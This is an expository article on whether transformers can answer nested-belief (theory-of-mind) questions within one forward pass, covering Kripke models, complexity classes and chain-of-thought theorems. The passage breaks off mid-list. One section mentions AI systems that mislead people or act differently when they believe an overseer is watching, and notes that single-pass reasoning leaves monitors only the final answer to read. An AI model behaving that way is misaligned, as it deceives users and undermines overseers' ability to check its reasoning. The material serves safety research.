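# How deeply transformers can reason about nested beliefs without chain-of-thought

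## Nested beliefs and answering in one forward pass

A nested belief is a belief about another belief, such as Anne's belief about where Bob thinks a ball is. Psychologists ask questions about nested beliefs to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and know. AI researchers now ask large language models the same kind of question. A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, and use it to answer, or it can answer immediately, in which case all the computation has to happen within a fixed number of layers.

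How much nesting that stack of layers can handle is hard to determine because people tend to confuse three numbers: how many times the word "thinks" occurs in the question, how many sequential steps the answer requires, and how many such steps a particular trained model can perform. For example, a question with four "thinks" may need only one step.

### One ball, three people

The classic test of belief attribution is the Sally-Anne task. In the version described in Bolander's *Seeing is Believing*, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. A child must then say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

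A slightly longer story allows deeper questions. Anne, Bob and Carol are in a room with a basket, a box, a drawer and a cupboard.

| Move | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carol puts the ball in the basket. | All three, together |
| 2 | Carol goes out to the garden. Bob moves the ball to the box. | Anne and Bob; Carol, secretly |
| 3 | Bob goes home. Anne moves the ball to the drawer. | Anne; Carol, secretly |
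| 4 | Anne goes home. Carol comes back in and moves the ball to the cupboard. | Carol |

From the garden Carol watches everything through a window, and neither Anne nor Bob suspects it. Nobody talks to anybody afterwards.

- Order 0: where is the ball? In the cupboard.
- Order 1: where does Anne think it is? In the drawer.
- Order 2: where does Anne think Bob thinks it is? In the box.
- Order 3: where does Anne think Bob thinks Carol thinks it is? In the basket.

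These answers assume that people go on believing what they last had reason to believe. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) calls this assumption the "principle of inertia" and turns it into explicit proof rules.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompting method for language models based on a procedure that can also be done by hand. The first step is to cut the full story down to Anne's version, which ends with move 3. Within Anne's version, Bob goes home before the ball reaches the drawer, so his version ends with move 2. Within Bob's version, Carol leaves after move 1, so hers ends there. The last step is to ask "where is the ball?" of the version that remains, which gives the answer "the basket".

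The word "inside" matters here because Carol knows that the ball is in the cupboard. Anyone who skips to the last name in the question and reports what Carol herself thinks will get the order-3 question wrong.

### Counting orders

The order of belief of a question, k, is the number of nested belief operators in it, where an operator is a phrase such as "Anne thinks that". Logicians call this count modal depth. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines a plain fact as having depth 0. Each operator adds 1 to the depth of whatever it governs, and "and" takes the larger depth of its two halves. "Anne thinks that Bob thinks it is late" therefore has order 2. "Anne thinks it is late, and Bob thinks it is early" has order 1, although it also contains "thinks" twice.

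Some papers count differently, enough to change what a headline result means. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) follows a convention from psychology that counts the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so the Sally-Anne question has order 2 there and order 1 here. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale called depth of mentalizing, which puts the same task at level zero.

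Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exceeded adult humans on sixth-order inferences, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) repeats the result. The test's levels count the respondent as one order, and You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that the levels also count mental-state verbs that stand side by side. By their recount, levels 2 to 6 correspond to orders 1, 2, 3, 3–4 and 3–4, so the "sixth-order" result is about orders 3 and 4. GPT-4 got 92.9% of the level-6 statements right against 82.1% for humans, but Street and colleagues' own statistical test found no significant difference between the two at that level.

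Even a correct count of operators describes only a question's wording. In the ball story, the order-3 question draws on three different moves, one for each added name. If all three people had watched the last move together, that single event would have answered every question in the list. Effective order, a measure from You and colleagues, captures this distinction.

### The story as a Kripke model

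Logicians represent a situation like this as a Kripke model, which consists of a set of possible worlds, a list of what is true in each, and arrows for every agent. An arrow from one world to another means that in the first world, the agent considers the second possible. The ball story needs four worlds, which we can name after the ball's location.

| World | Anne's arrow leads to | Bob's arrow leads to | Carol's arrow leads to |
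|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard (the actual world) | Drawer | Box | Cupboard |
| Drawer | Drawer | Box | Basket |
| Box | Box | Box | Basket |
| Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |

In such a model, B_a φ ("agent a believes φ") is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that a's arrows reach from w.

Let p be "the ball is in the box". To check whether Anne believes that Bob believes p, we start in the actual world, Cupboard, and follow Anne's arrow to Drawer, then Bob's arrow from Drawer to Box. Since p is true in Box, Anne believes that Bob believes p, even though p is false in the actual world. The order-3 question requires following one more arrow, Carol's, from Box to Basket. Checking a formula against a given model in this way is called model checking.

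Everyone in the ball story is certain, though often wrong, so each person has exactly one arrow per world. A person who is uncertain has more than one. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who are on their way to a job interview. Each knows whether they will be on time, but not whether the other will. Bob's arrows therefore lead to two worlds, one where Alice is on time and one where she is late. Alice knows which it is in both worlds, so Bob knows that she knows whether she will be on time, without knowing whether she will be. Checking this requires looking at both worlds, and deeper nesting can multiply the number of paths to follow.

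Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) can also generate the model from the story by starting with an initial model and updating it for each event. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) does this for Sally and Anne, with one update each for placing the marble, leaving, moving the marble and returning, and then checks that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

### Knowledge and belief

The arrows allowed in a model depend on whether it represents knowledge or belief. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, requires each agent's arrows to form an equivalence relation, so every world must have an arrow to itself. An agent therefore always considers the actual world possible, and anything the agent knows must be true.

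The ball story breaks that rule at once. Anne's only arrow from Cupboard goes to Drawer, so she has ruled out the world she lives in. For beliefs that may be false, logicians usually turn to KD45, which drops the arrow from each world to itself and keeps three weaker conditions:

- Seriality: every world has at least one outgoing arrow for each agent. Nobody believes a contradiction.
- Transitivity: two arrows of the same agent in a row always have a direct arrow alongside them. If Anne believes something, she believes that she believes it.
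- The Euclidean property: any two worlds that an agent's arrows reach from the same place have arrows to each other. If Anne does not believe something, she believes that she does not.

The table above meets all three. Follow any person's arrow twice and the second step stays where the first one ended.

Both logics assume idealised agents who believe every logical truth and every consequence of what they believe. This problem is known as logical omniscience, and *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four remedies. The logics therefore determine the correct answer to a puzzle about perfect reasoners, but they don't predict how well a person or a language model will do on it.

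### What happens in a forward pass

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares each position with earlier ones and copies in a weighted mix of information from the best matches. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the list at the final position gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

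The number of layers is fixed, so a 64-layer model uses 64 layers for both the ball story and a novel. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, which makes the computation wider but not deeper. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes information in one pass as travelling at most as many steps as there are layers. The paper builds on an earlier result that places everything a single pass can compute in TC0, a class of shallow circuits.

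When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result that took every layer to compute is available to the first layer of that pass. Writing ten tokens gives the model ten passes in sequence. After writing "in Anne's version, Bob left while the ball was in the box", a model can start its next pass from that result, but a model that answers immediately has to get from Anne to Bob to Carol in one pass or find a shortcut that avoids those steps.

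### What "without chain-of-thought" means in practice

Experimenters keep a model from reasoning in writing in several ways, and the differences matter when comparing results.

The simplest way to prevent chain-of-thought is to switch off the reasoning mode that many recent models have. You et al. did this with the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Another method is to force an immediate answer. Street et al. didn't let their models write anything and instead compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "true" and "false", in various capitalisations, as the next token. He et al. cut off their models' reasoning after a set number of tokens, in some runs after zero, and made them answer immediately.

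He and colleagues also tested filler by letting a model finish its chain, replacing the chain with meaningless text of the same length, and then asking for the answer. Filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no intermediate results to read back, so it adds parallel computation without adding sequential depth. In principle this could help a little, since some problems benefit from extra parallel computation, but it made hardly any difference in their experiments. On a puzzle about tracking an object's rotations, Qwen3 models scored at most 3% without a chain, with or without filler.

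Hidden reasoning is harder to rule out in closed models. For their main runs on GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, You and colleagues did not request extended thinking, but this does not guarantee that it was disabled. The provider controls the default, which may include some reasoning, and the experimenter may never see those tokens. For the runs in which they wanted thinking enabled, You and colleagues called Gemini 3 Flash under its default alias, which suggests that its default may include thinking. An experimenter who runs an open model locally can inspect every token.

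This uncertainty mostly affects how to interpret high scores. If a closed model scores well on its default setting, nobody outside the company can be sure that it answered in one pass. Hidden reasoning is unlikely to explain a low score, since it would normally have helped.

Even a direct answer often takes more than one forward pass. "Box" may be a single token, but "in the box by the window" takes several, and each pass reads the tokens before it. He and colleagues point out that a short answer of fixed length changes little in theory, because a fixed number of passes through a fixed number of layers is still a fixed depth. If the answer grows with the problem, its tokens have to count as part of the reasoning. The practical risk is that a model restates the question or explains itself before answering. Street and colleagues avoid this by scoring a single next token.

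### Why it matters what a model writes down

Wagner and colleagues call the ability to handle social information essential for AI trust and safety, and nested beliefs are a large part of that ability. A system that misleads someone, or that behaves differently when it believes an overseer is watching, has to track what other people believe, sometimes including what they believe about the system itself. Developers and auditors can read a chain-of-thought for signs of such reasoning, but if a model can work out nested beliefs in a single forward pass, they can read only its answer. Even when a model needs the chain, its reasoning may not be transparent. He and colleagues stress that their proofs that some tasks require a chain do not depend on that chain being honest or legible to humans.

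### A ladder of difficulty

Researchers use a hierarchy of classes from complexity theory to state precisely which questions can be answered in a fixed number of layers. Each class consists of the problems that can be solved with a certain amount of computing resources, and each contains the ones below it. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The circuits in the first three rows all have polynomial size.

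| Class | Resources | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does the word "drawer" occur anywhere in the story? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which can count | Did the ball move an even number of times? |
| NC1 | Two-input gates, with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length | Five cups stand in a row. In what order are they after this list of swaps? |
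| L | Memory that grows as the logarithm of the input length, enough for a few pointers | Each square of a board has one arrow to another square. Do the arrows lead from start to goal? |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess | Is there any route through these one-way streets from the station to the museum? |
| P | Polynomial time | Is this formula about beliefs true at this world of this Kripke model? |
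| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Is there any Kripke model at all that makes this formula about several agents' beliefs true? |

The cup problem is a word problem, in which the task is to multiply a sequence of elements of a finite group. Here each element is a rearrangement of the cups. The question in the last row is called satisfiability. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the proof that model checking is in P and list satisfiability for two or more agents among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

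Of the neighbouring classes on the ladder, only the lowest two, AC0 and TC0, are known to differ, because TC0 circuits can decide whether a count is odd or even and AC0 circuits cannot. Most researchers believe that the other neighbouring classes also differ, but nobody has proved it for any pair. Some classes further apart are known to differ. For example, NL is strictly smaller than PSPACE, so at least one of the two steps between them must lead to a strictly larger class, but nobody knows which.

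The separation that matters most for transformers, between TC0 and NC1, is among those not yet proved. The conclusion by He and colleagues that no single forward pass can keep up with ever longer sequences of rearrangements of five objects depends on the assumption that the two classes differ.

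## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one forward pass stays inside TC0 for every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each position holds a constant multiple of log n bits. That is enough to store the location of any other token, but too little to store a long text.

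### Turning a transformer into a circuit

The proof builds the circuit one transformer layer at a time, mostly out of lookup tables. A value of c log n bits has only n^c possible settings, so a circuit can compute any function of it using a table with n^c rows. A level of NOT gates and a level of AND gates select the matching row, and a level of OR gates outputs the result, so the table has depth 3 and polynomial size.

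Each transformer layer then takes five stages, and every stage runs at all positions at once:

1. A table scores how well a position matches each of the others (depth 3).
2. Majority gates add up the n scores. Call the depth of this addition D; it does not depend on n.
3. Another table divides each score by the total and multiplies it by what the other position holds (depth 3).
4. Majority gates add up the n weighted results (depth D).
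5. A last table applies the small network that follows attention (depth 3).

Each layer therefore takes 9 + 2D levels of gates. Reading in the tokens adds another 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d. For 64 layers, the depth is 579 + 128D, however long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one program with very little memory can print the right circuit for every input length, a property theorists call uniformity. Without uniformity, a family of circuits could have the answers to unsolvable problems built in, one for each length, so comparing these families with ordinary complexity classes such as P would make little sense.

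The theorem implies that if TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. This assumption is weaker than assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

### Coarser numbers and sharper attention

The proof's circuit uses majority gates only to add n numbers. A transformer that cannot add accurately is limited to AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without gates for counting.

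When numbers are stored at constant precision, adding the same number repeatedly eventually stops changing the sum. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a very coarse number format in which 4 + 5 comes to 8, because the format has no 9, and adding another 1 still leaves 8. They prove that one type of transformer, which has no information about word order, can check whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

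He and colleagues rely on a 2024 theorem by Li and colleagues that places all constant-precision transformers in AC0. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming any unproved conjecture, that an AC0 circuit does hardly better than chance at telling whether a long random string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones.

Hard attention, in which each position copies from its single best match instead of taking a weighted mix, also keeps a transformer within AC0. If the model instead averages over all positions that tie for best match, it can count again, and the bound goes back up to TC0.

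Real models use a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking AC0 is the class that applies to them. But 16 or 32 bits can still support a lot of computation on inputs of ordinary length. Most theorists assume logarithmic precision, which allows transformers more computational power and so gives stronger results about what they cannot do.

### Padding adds width, looping adds depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if they get enough blank tokens after the input. An upper bound alone leaves open whether they can.

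The proof uses a logical description of TC0 as exactly those properties of a text that a formula can state by quantifying over positions, using phrases such as "for some position i", "for every position j" and "for most pairs of positions". In a text of n tokens, there are n^k ways to assign positions to a formula's k variables, and the transformer uses one blank token for each. A formula with two variables therefore needs 40,000 blanks for a text of 200 tokens. Each blank computes whether the formula holds for its assignment, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. The formula is the same for all inputs, so the number of layers is too.

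With polynomially many blanks, these transformers compute exactly uniform TC0. They are slightly idealised because they use the averaging form of hard attention. Ordinary attention can approximate this at any given length, but the approximation breaks down on longer texts.

Filler tokens are padding of this kind, so no amount of filler gets a model out of TC0.

A transformer can gain depth by looping, which means running the same block of layers several times. The number of repetitions can grow with the input length n. With padding and about log n repetitions, a looped transformer computes exactly TC1, the problems that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. TC1 contains NC1, L and NL. With (log n)^d repetitions, the transformer reaches TC^d, where the circuits have depth (log n)^d. Ordinary language models do not loop, but the result shows that little extra depth would be enough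 to solve the problems in TC1, since log n increases by only one each time the input length doubles.

### Following a thousand pointers in eleven layers

Suppose each locker in a row holds a slip with the number of another locker, and a text lists all the slips: 7 leads to 3, 3 leads to 12, 12 leads to 5, and so on. The task is to find the locker we reach if we start at 7 and follow k slips. Each lookup is called a hop, and its result determines the next lookup. A method called pointer doubling can follow k hops in far fewer than k layers.

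The first layer combines the two halves of each slip, so that one position holds "7 leads to 3" and another holds "3 leads to 12". The second layer combines slips that share a locker. The position with "3 leads to 12" retrieves "7 leads to 3" from earlier in the text and now holds "7 leads to 12 in two hops". The layer does this for all the slips at the same time. The third layer combines two-hop records into four-hop records, and the fourth combines those into eight-hop records.

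The question comes at the end of the text, where the model uses these records as they become available. In the second layer, it reads a one-hop record and moves from 7 to 3. In the third, it reads a two-hop record that starts at 3, which brings it three hops from the start. In the fourth, it moves another four hops, for a total of seven.

| Layers | Hops covered by the longest records | Hops the question can have followed |
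|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 512 | 511 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

The minimum for k = 1,000 is eleven layers. To reach exactly 1,000, the question position reads only the records whose lengths add up to 1,000 (8, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512) and does nothing in the other layers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a similar task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. A model starts at the last word of a sequence, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same word, moves to the word right after it, and repeats this k times. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers suffice, where the brackets mean rounding down. For k = 1,000, log₂ k is just under 10 and rounds down to 9, so 11 layers are enough.

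### Could a transformer do it in fewer layers?

The number of layers a transformer needs for k hops probably must grow in proportion to log k, but the proof depends on a well-known conjecture about networks of many computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that the number of rounds such a network needs to tell one ring of N points from two separate rings of N/2 points each must grow in proportion to log N. Sanford and colleagues connect this to transformers by showing that a layer corresponds to roughly one round.

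The bound also applies only to transformers in which the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side in a layer) and the amount of information at each position grow more slowly than the length of the input. Sanford and colleagues let the small network at each position compute any function, so without this limit, one position could hold the whole input and compute the answer by itself, and depth would no longer matter.

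Unconditional results cover less. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path to its end before backing up. It proves that when the graph has many connections, the size of a single layer (heads times width times precision) must grow with the square of the number of nodes. With two layers, a size that grows little faster than the number of nodes is enough. For more layers, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) explains that exactly how fast depth must grow with k cannot be determined theoretically, because limits on TC0 are too hard to prove. Existing proofs either restrict which positions the model can attend to or replace simple hops with a more complicated task.

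### Beyond doubling

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how many steps a model can follow in chains of facts like the locker slips. It finds that with L attention layers, the maximum is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps, depending on the order in which the text gives the facts. For eleven layers, the lower figure is 1,023 steps, the same as in the doubling result, and the upper figure is 29,524.

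The difference comes from how many neighbours a record can join with in one layer. If the text lists the slips in the order of the chain, each record can join only with the one before it, because attention reaches only earlier text. Suppose instead that the text gives "7 leads to 3", "12 leads to 5", and then "3 leads to 12". The last slip belongs in the middle of the chain and comes after both of its neighbours, so it can join with both in one layer. If the whole text is ordered this way, records triple in length at every layer. After four layers, the model has followed 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 hops from the question instead of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

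These figures assume that every position can store everything it collects and that information moves only by Tian and colleagues' matching rules. A three-layer transformer they trained did reach the predicted maximum. The two limits are close for small L (3 and 4 steps for three layers), so the order of the facts matters mainly for long chains.

### Five cups and the word problem

Following slips is easy to speed up because a long record, like a short one, lists only where you start and where you end up. Theorists who want a task that stays hard usually use the word problem from the previous section, in which we have to give the final order of a row of cups after many rearrangements.

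Whether a fixed number of layers can find the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements depends on which rearrangements are allowed. If their order makes no difference, as when someone turns a dial by various amounts, counting how often each one occurs is enough, and majority gates can count. Many other cases break down into a fixed number of such counting problems. Mathematicians call groups of either kind solvable, and their word problems all lie in TC0. The rearrangements of four cups form a solvable group.

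With five cups this no longer works. The 120 rearrangements form a group called S5, and the 60 that take an even number of swaps form a smaller group, A5, which does not break down any further. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of A5 is NC1-complete, so every problem in NC1 can be translated into it by a very simple rewriting. A TC0 circuit that solved it could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC1. This means the word problem of A5 lies outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which nobody has proved.

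The problem is easy if the number of rounds can grow with n. A computer can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes about log₂ n rounds, or ten for 1,000 rearrangements. Solving the problem in the same number of rounds for every n seems impossible.

### The ceiling of a task

If a task is outside TC0, that only means every shallow circuit gets some inputs wrong, and those might be one in a billion. To measure how accurate a model can be, He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit reaches on it. They fix limits on the circuit's depth and size before letting the inputs grow. Without these limits, the ceiling would always be 100%, because a large enough circuit can store the answer to every input of a given length.

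They then distinguish three degrees of seriality, from the weakest to the strongest:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of the inputs, once these are long enough.
- It is maximally serial if shallow circuits do no better than guessing, apart from a negligible amount.

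Word problems with random inputs show how far apart tasks can be:

| What happens in the task | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of a dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 |
| Even rearrangements of four cups, plus turns of a dial with 5 positions | 1/60 | 1 |
| All rearrangements of five cups (S5) | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| Even rearrangements of five cups (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 |

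The task in the third row has a shortcut: a shallow circuit can compute whether the overall result is even or odd by counting the odd rearrangements. This rules out half of the 120 possible orders, so a guess among the rest is twice as likely to be right. The task is therefore not maximally serial, though it is still average-case serial. A5 has no such shortcut and is maximally serial.

The degree also depends on which inputs come up. Suppose that in nearly all lists, at most three entries from A5 move any cups. A shallow circuit can pick out those entries and combine them, so its accuracy approaches 100%. The task is then only inherently serial, although the group is the same. A set of belief questions would also have a ceiling in this sense, and it would depend just as much on the set's stories and questions.

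All the claims about S5 and A5 assume that TC0 does not contain NC1. He and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, that every family of shallow circuits fails at all sufficiently large lengths and not just at infinitely many. They need no such assumption for constant-precision transformers, because the unconditional result about AC0 shows that the odd-or-even task is maximally serial for those models.

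Random lists from A5 are as hard as the worst ones, because we can turn any list into one that looks random and still recover the original result. Between every two neighbouring rearrangements, we insert a random rearrangement and the one that undoes it, then merge each with its neighbour. We also add a random rearrangement at each end. The new list looks completely random, but we can work out the original result from the new one. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, we could run many copies in parallel on different randomized versions of the same list and combine their answers. This would solve every list, which contradicts the assumption that shallow circuits can't.

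### What erasing a chain does

According to He et al.'s Necessity theorem, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling if someone replaces its finished chain-of-thought with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a copy of the question. This holds for any transformer and any training method.

The proof is short. Once the chain of thought is replaced, the answer depends only on the question and the replacement text. A shallow circuit can produce that text, and one more forward pass produces the answer, so together they form a somewhat deeper circuit that still has fixed depth. The theorem needs no unproved assumption; one is needed only to give a number for the ceiling, such as 1/60 for A5.

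The Depth theorem shows that if a model beats the ceiling by some margin, then the distribution of chains of thought produced by any shallow computation differs from the model's by at least that margin, on average over the inputs. So the steps of a useful chain have to build on one another, and their number has to grow with the input. The Locality theorem shows that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the completed chain, since the model itself needs only one more pass to do so.

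The same bounds apply to models that feed hidden vectors back into themselves instead of written tokens.

### How much a longer chain helps

A chain of thought has to grow with the input to take a model beyond TC0, and about log n tokens is still too few for an input of length n. The number of possible chains of that length is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and find the one the model would have written.

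*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) extends this to somewhat longer chains and collects known theoretical results for other lengths. The third row below comes from He and colleagues instead.

| Tokens in the chain | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| A fixed number, or about log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About (log n)² | Nothing outside TC1 |
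| n | The word problem of A5, among other things |
| Any polynomial in n | Every problem in P |

With n tokens, the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, so it needs to apply only one rearrangement per pass. The last row follows from a more general result by Li and colleagues that a chain of T tokens can evaluate any circuit with about T gates, one gate at a time. Their result allows a different model for each input length.

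Loops need fewer steps than chains here. Xu and Sato show that (log n)^k loops can compute everything in TC^k, while a chain with the same number of tokens stays within TC^(k−1). Each loop updates every position in the text at once, whereas each pass in a chain adds only one token.

The minimum chain length for a given problem is harder to establish. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, for one type of hard attention, that the chain needed to decide whether a count is odd or even grows in proportion to the input length. He et al. conjecture that transformers with ordinary attention need a chain of at least about n / log n tokens to solve the word problem of A5 on inputs of length n, but this remains open.

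### Why none of this forbids order 4

All these impossibility results are about inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their bounds apply only when the input length n is large enough, and that transformers may easily solve the same problems when n is small. The theorems do not give the threshold, which for a particular model could be twenty rearrangements or more than anyone will ever test.

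Nested belief questions involve only a few steps of nesting. An order-4 question has four, however long the story is. Even if every "thinks" required a full hop, pointer doubling would need ⌊log₂ 4⌋ + 2 = 4 layers, and large models have dozens. Working out who believes what from the story may take more layers, but how many depends on the story, not on the number of operators.

Short texts also don't meet the conditions of some of the theorems. The lower bound for hops assumes that a single position holds far less information than the whole input. Large language models commonly use several thousand numbers per token, and a typical false-belief story has fewer tokens than that.

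The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The second task in the table of ceilings has a ceiling of 1, yet the small transformers that He and colleagues trained on it without chain-of-thought got only a quarter of the long inputs right. A model with 64 layers may well fail at order 4, but no theorem about TC0 requires it to, so the cause would have to be what it learned.

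## How hard nested knowledge and belief are in epistemic logic

The difficulty of a belief question depends on what the solver is given. Model checking starts from a complete Kripke model, while satisfiability starts from only a formula. A reader of a story is given a starting situation and a series of events, and must work out what everyone believes at the end. Logicians treat this task as model checking for dynamic epistemic logic (DEL).

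Many cognitive scientists call theory of mind intractable, but van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) point out that few of them specify what they mean. Deeper nesting makes some theory-of-mind problems much harder but has little effect on the difficulty of others.

### Checking a formula against a given model

So far we have answered questions about the ball story by following arrows from the actual world. This works well as long as everyone is certain. If each person has four arrows per world, an order-10 question has 4^10 paths, which is about a million. A labelling algorithm avoids this by starting with the innermost part of the formula:

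1. List the parts of the formula from the shortest to the longest.
2. For a plain fact, mark each world "yes" or "no".
3. For "not" and "and", combine the marks that are already there.
4. For "a believes ψ", mark a world "yes" if all of a's arrows from it lead to worlds with a "yes" for ψ.
5. Read the answer for the whole formula at the actual world.

For "Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks the ball is in the basket", the marks are as follows.

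| Part of the formula | Cupboard (actual) | Drawer | Box | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is in the basket | no | no | no | yes |
| Carol thinks so | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob thinks Carol thinks so | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks so | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Evaluating each operator requires checking each of one person's arrows once, so the running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. With four worlds and four arrows from each, an order-10 question takes 10 × 16 = 160 lookups instead of about a million.

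We can also translate the formula into first-order logic, where A, B and C stand for the three people's arrows and w for the actual world:

∀x (A(w,x) → ∀y (B(x,y) → ∀z (C(y,z) → basket(z))))

A circuit can evaluate each "for every world" in two levels of gates. OR gates check that each possible arrow is either missing or leads to a world with a "yes", and an AND gate combines the results. An order-3 question needs six such levels and one level of NOT gates for the missing arrows, however many worlds the model has. Checking any fixed formula is therefore in AC0, well within the TC0 limit on a single forward pass.

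If the formula is also part of the input, it can grow with the model, and each extra level of nesting makes this circuit deeper. The problem is then P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every problem in P can be translated into it. *Complexity of Polyadic Boolean Modal Logics* (2022) calls this version combined complexity and shows that it remains P-complete for a much richer logic, in which formulas can also refer to missing arrows.

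Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2011) prove in *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* that a single kind of operator is enough to make CTL model checking P-complete. "Inherently sequential" means that a parallel computer probably cannot speed the problem up much, even with polynomially many processors. If it could, P would equal NC, the class of problems that such computers can solve in time polynomial in log n.

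Their proof uses a type of computation that resembles a two-player game, where the worlds are positions and the arrows are moves. The first player can win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. The formula for this alternates between "considers it possible that" and "believes that". It needs one operator for each move of the game, so the nesting has to grow with the input for the problem to be this hard.

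Beyersdorff and colleagues use models with one set of arrows, which need not meet the conditions of S5. But we can turn any such model into an S5 model with two agents, Anne and Bob. For each arrow from u to v, we add a halfway world that Anne cannot tell apart from u and Bob cannot tell apart from v, and we mark the halfway worlds so that formulas can pick them out. One step along the original arrow becomes a step for Anne followed by a step for Bob. This doubles the nesting, but the problem is still P-complete.

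Ordinary sentences can also mix the two kinds of operator. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues give an example from Watergate in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995): Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows about the burglary. "Does not know whether" means that Dean considers it possible that Nixon knows this and also possible that he does not.

Without this mixing, the problem gets easier. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that model checking is complete for LOGCFL, a class between NL and P, when formulas use only "believes" and never put it under a negation, as in the ball questions. Circuits of logarithmic depth can solve every problem in LOGCFL.

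### Finding out whether any model exists

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any model makes a given formula true. For example, no model makes it true that Anne knows the ball is not in the box and also knows that Bob knows it is, because whatever someone knows must be true. If we replace "know" with "believe" throughout, the formula becomes satisfiable, since Anne may believe that Bob is mistaken.

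For one agent, the problem is NP-complete in both S5 and KD45. NP lies between P and PSPACE and consists of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the solution is a model, which the labelling algorithm can check quickly. The problem is in NP only if every satisfiable formula has a small enough model.

Ladner proved the result for S5 in 1977, and *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) gives a proof that covers several logics. Suppose a formula φ is true at a world s of some model, possibly an infinite one. We keep s. For each part of φ of the form "Anne believes ψ" that is false at s, one of Anne's arrows must lead from s to a world where ψ is false, so we keep one such world. We then discard the other worlds.

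The smaller model still works because Anne's arrows lead to the same worlds from every world she considers possible. A counterexample we kept for s therefore also works for the other worlds we kept. A formula of length |φ| has at most |φ| parts, and at least one of them is a plain fact, which needs no counterexample, so at most |φ| worlds remain, including s.

For the same reason, one person's nested beliefs add nothing. "Anne believes that Anne believes p" is equivalent to "Anne believes p".

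Halpern and Rêgo trace the difference between NP and PSPACE to negative introspection, the principle behind the Euclidean property of KD45. They consider single-agent logics that require any combination of four standard conditions on the arrows. Satisfiability is NP-complete when the conditions include the Euclidean property and PSPACE-complete otherwise.

With two or more agents, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete even in S5, a result that goes back to Halpern and Moses (1985), in *A Guide to the Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. To see why the small-model argument fails, imagine a row of coins and a formula that makes these claims:

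- Anne is unsure about coin 1.
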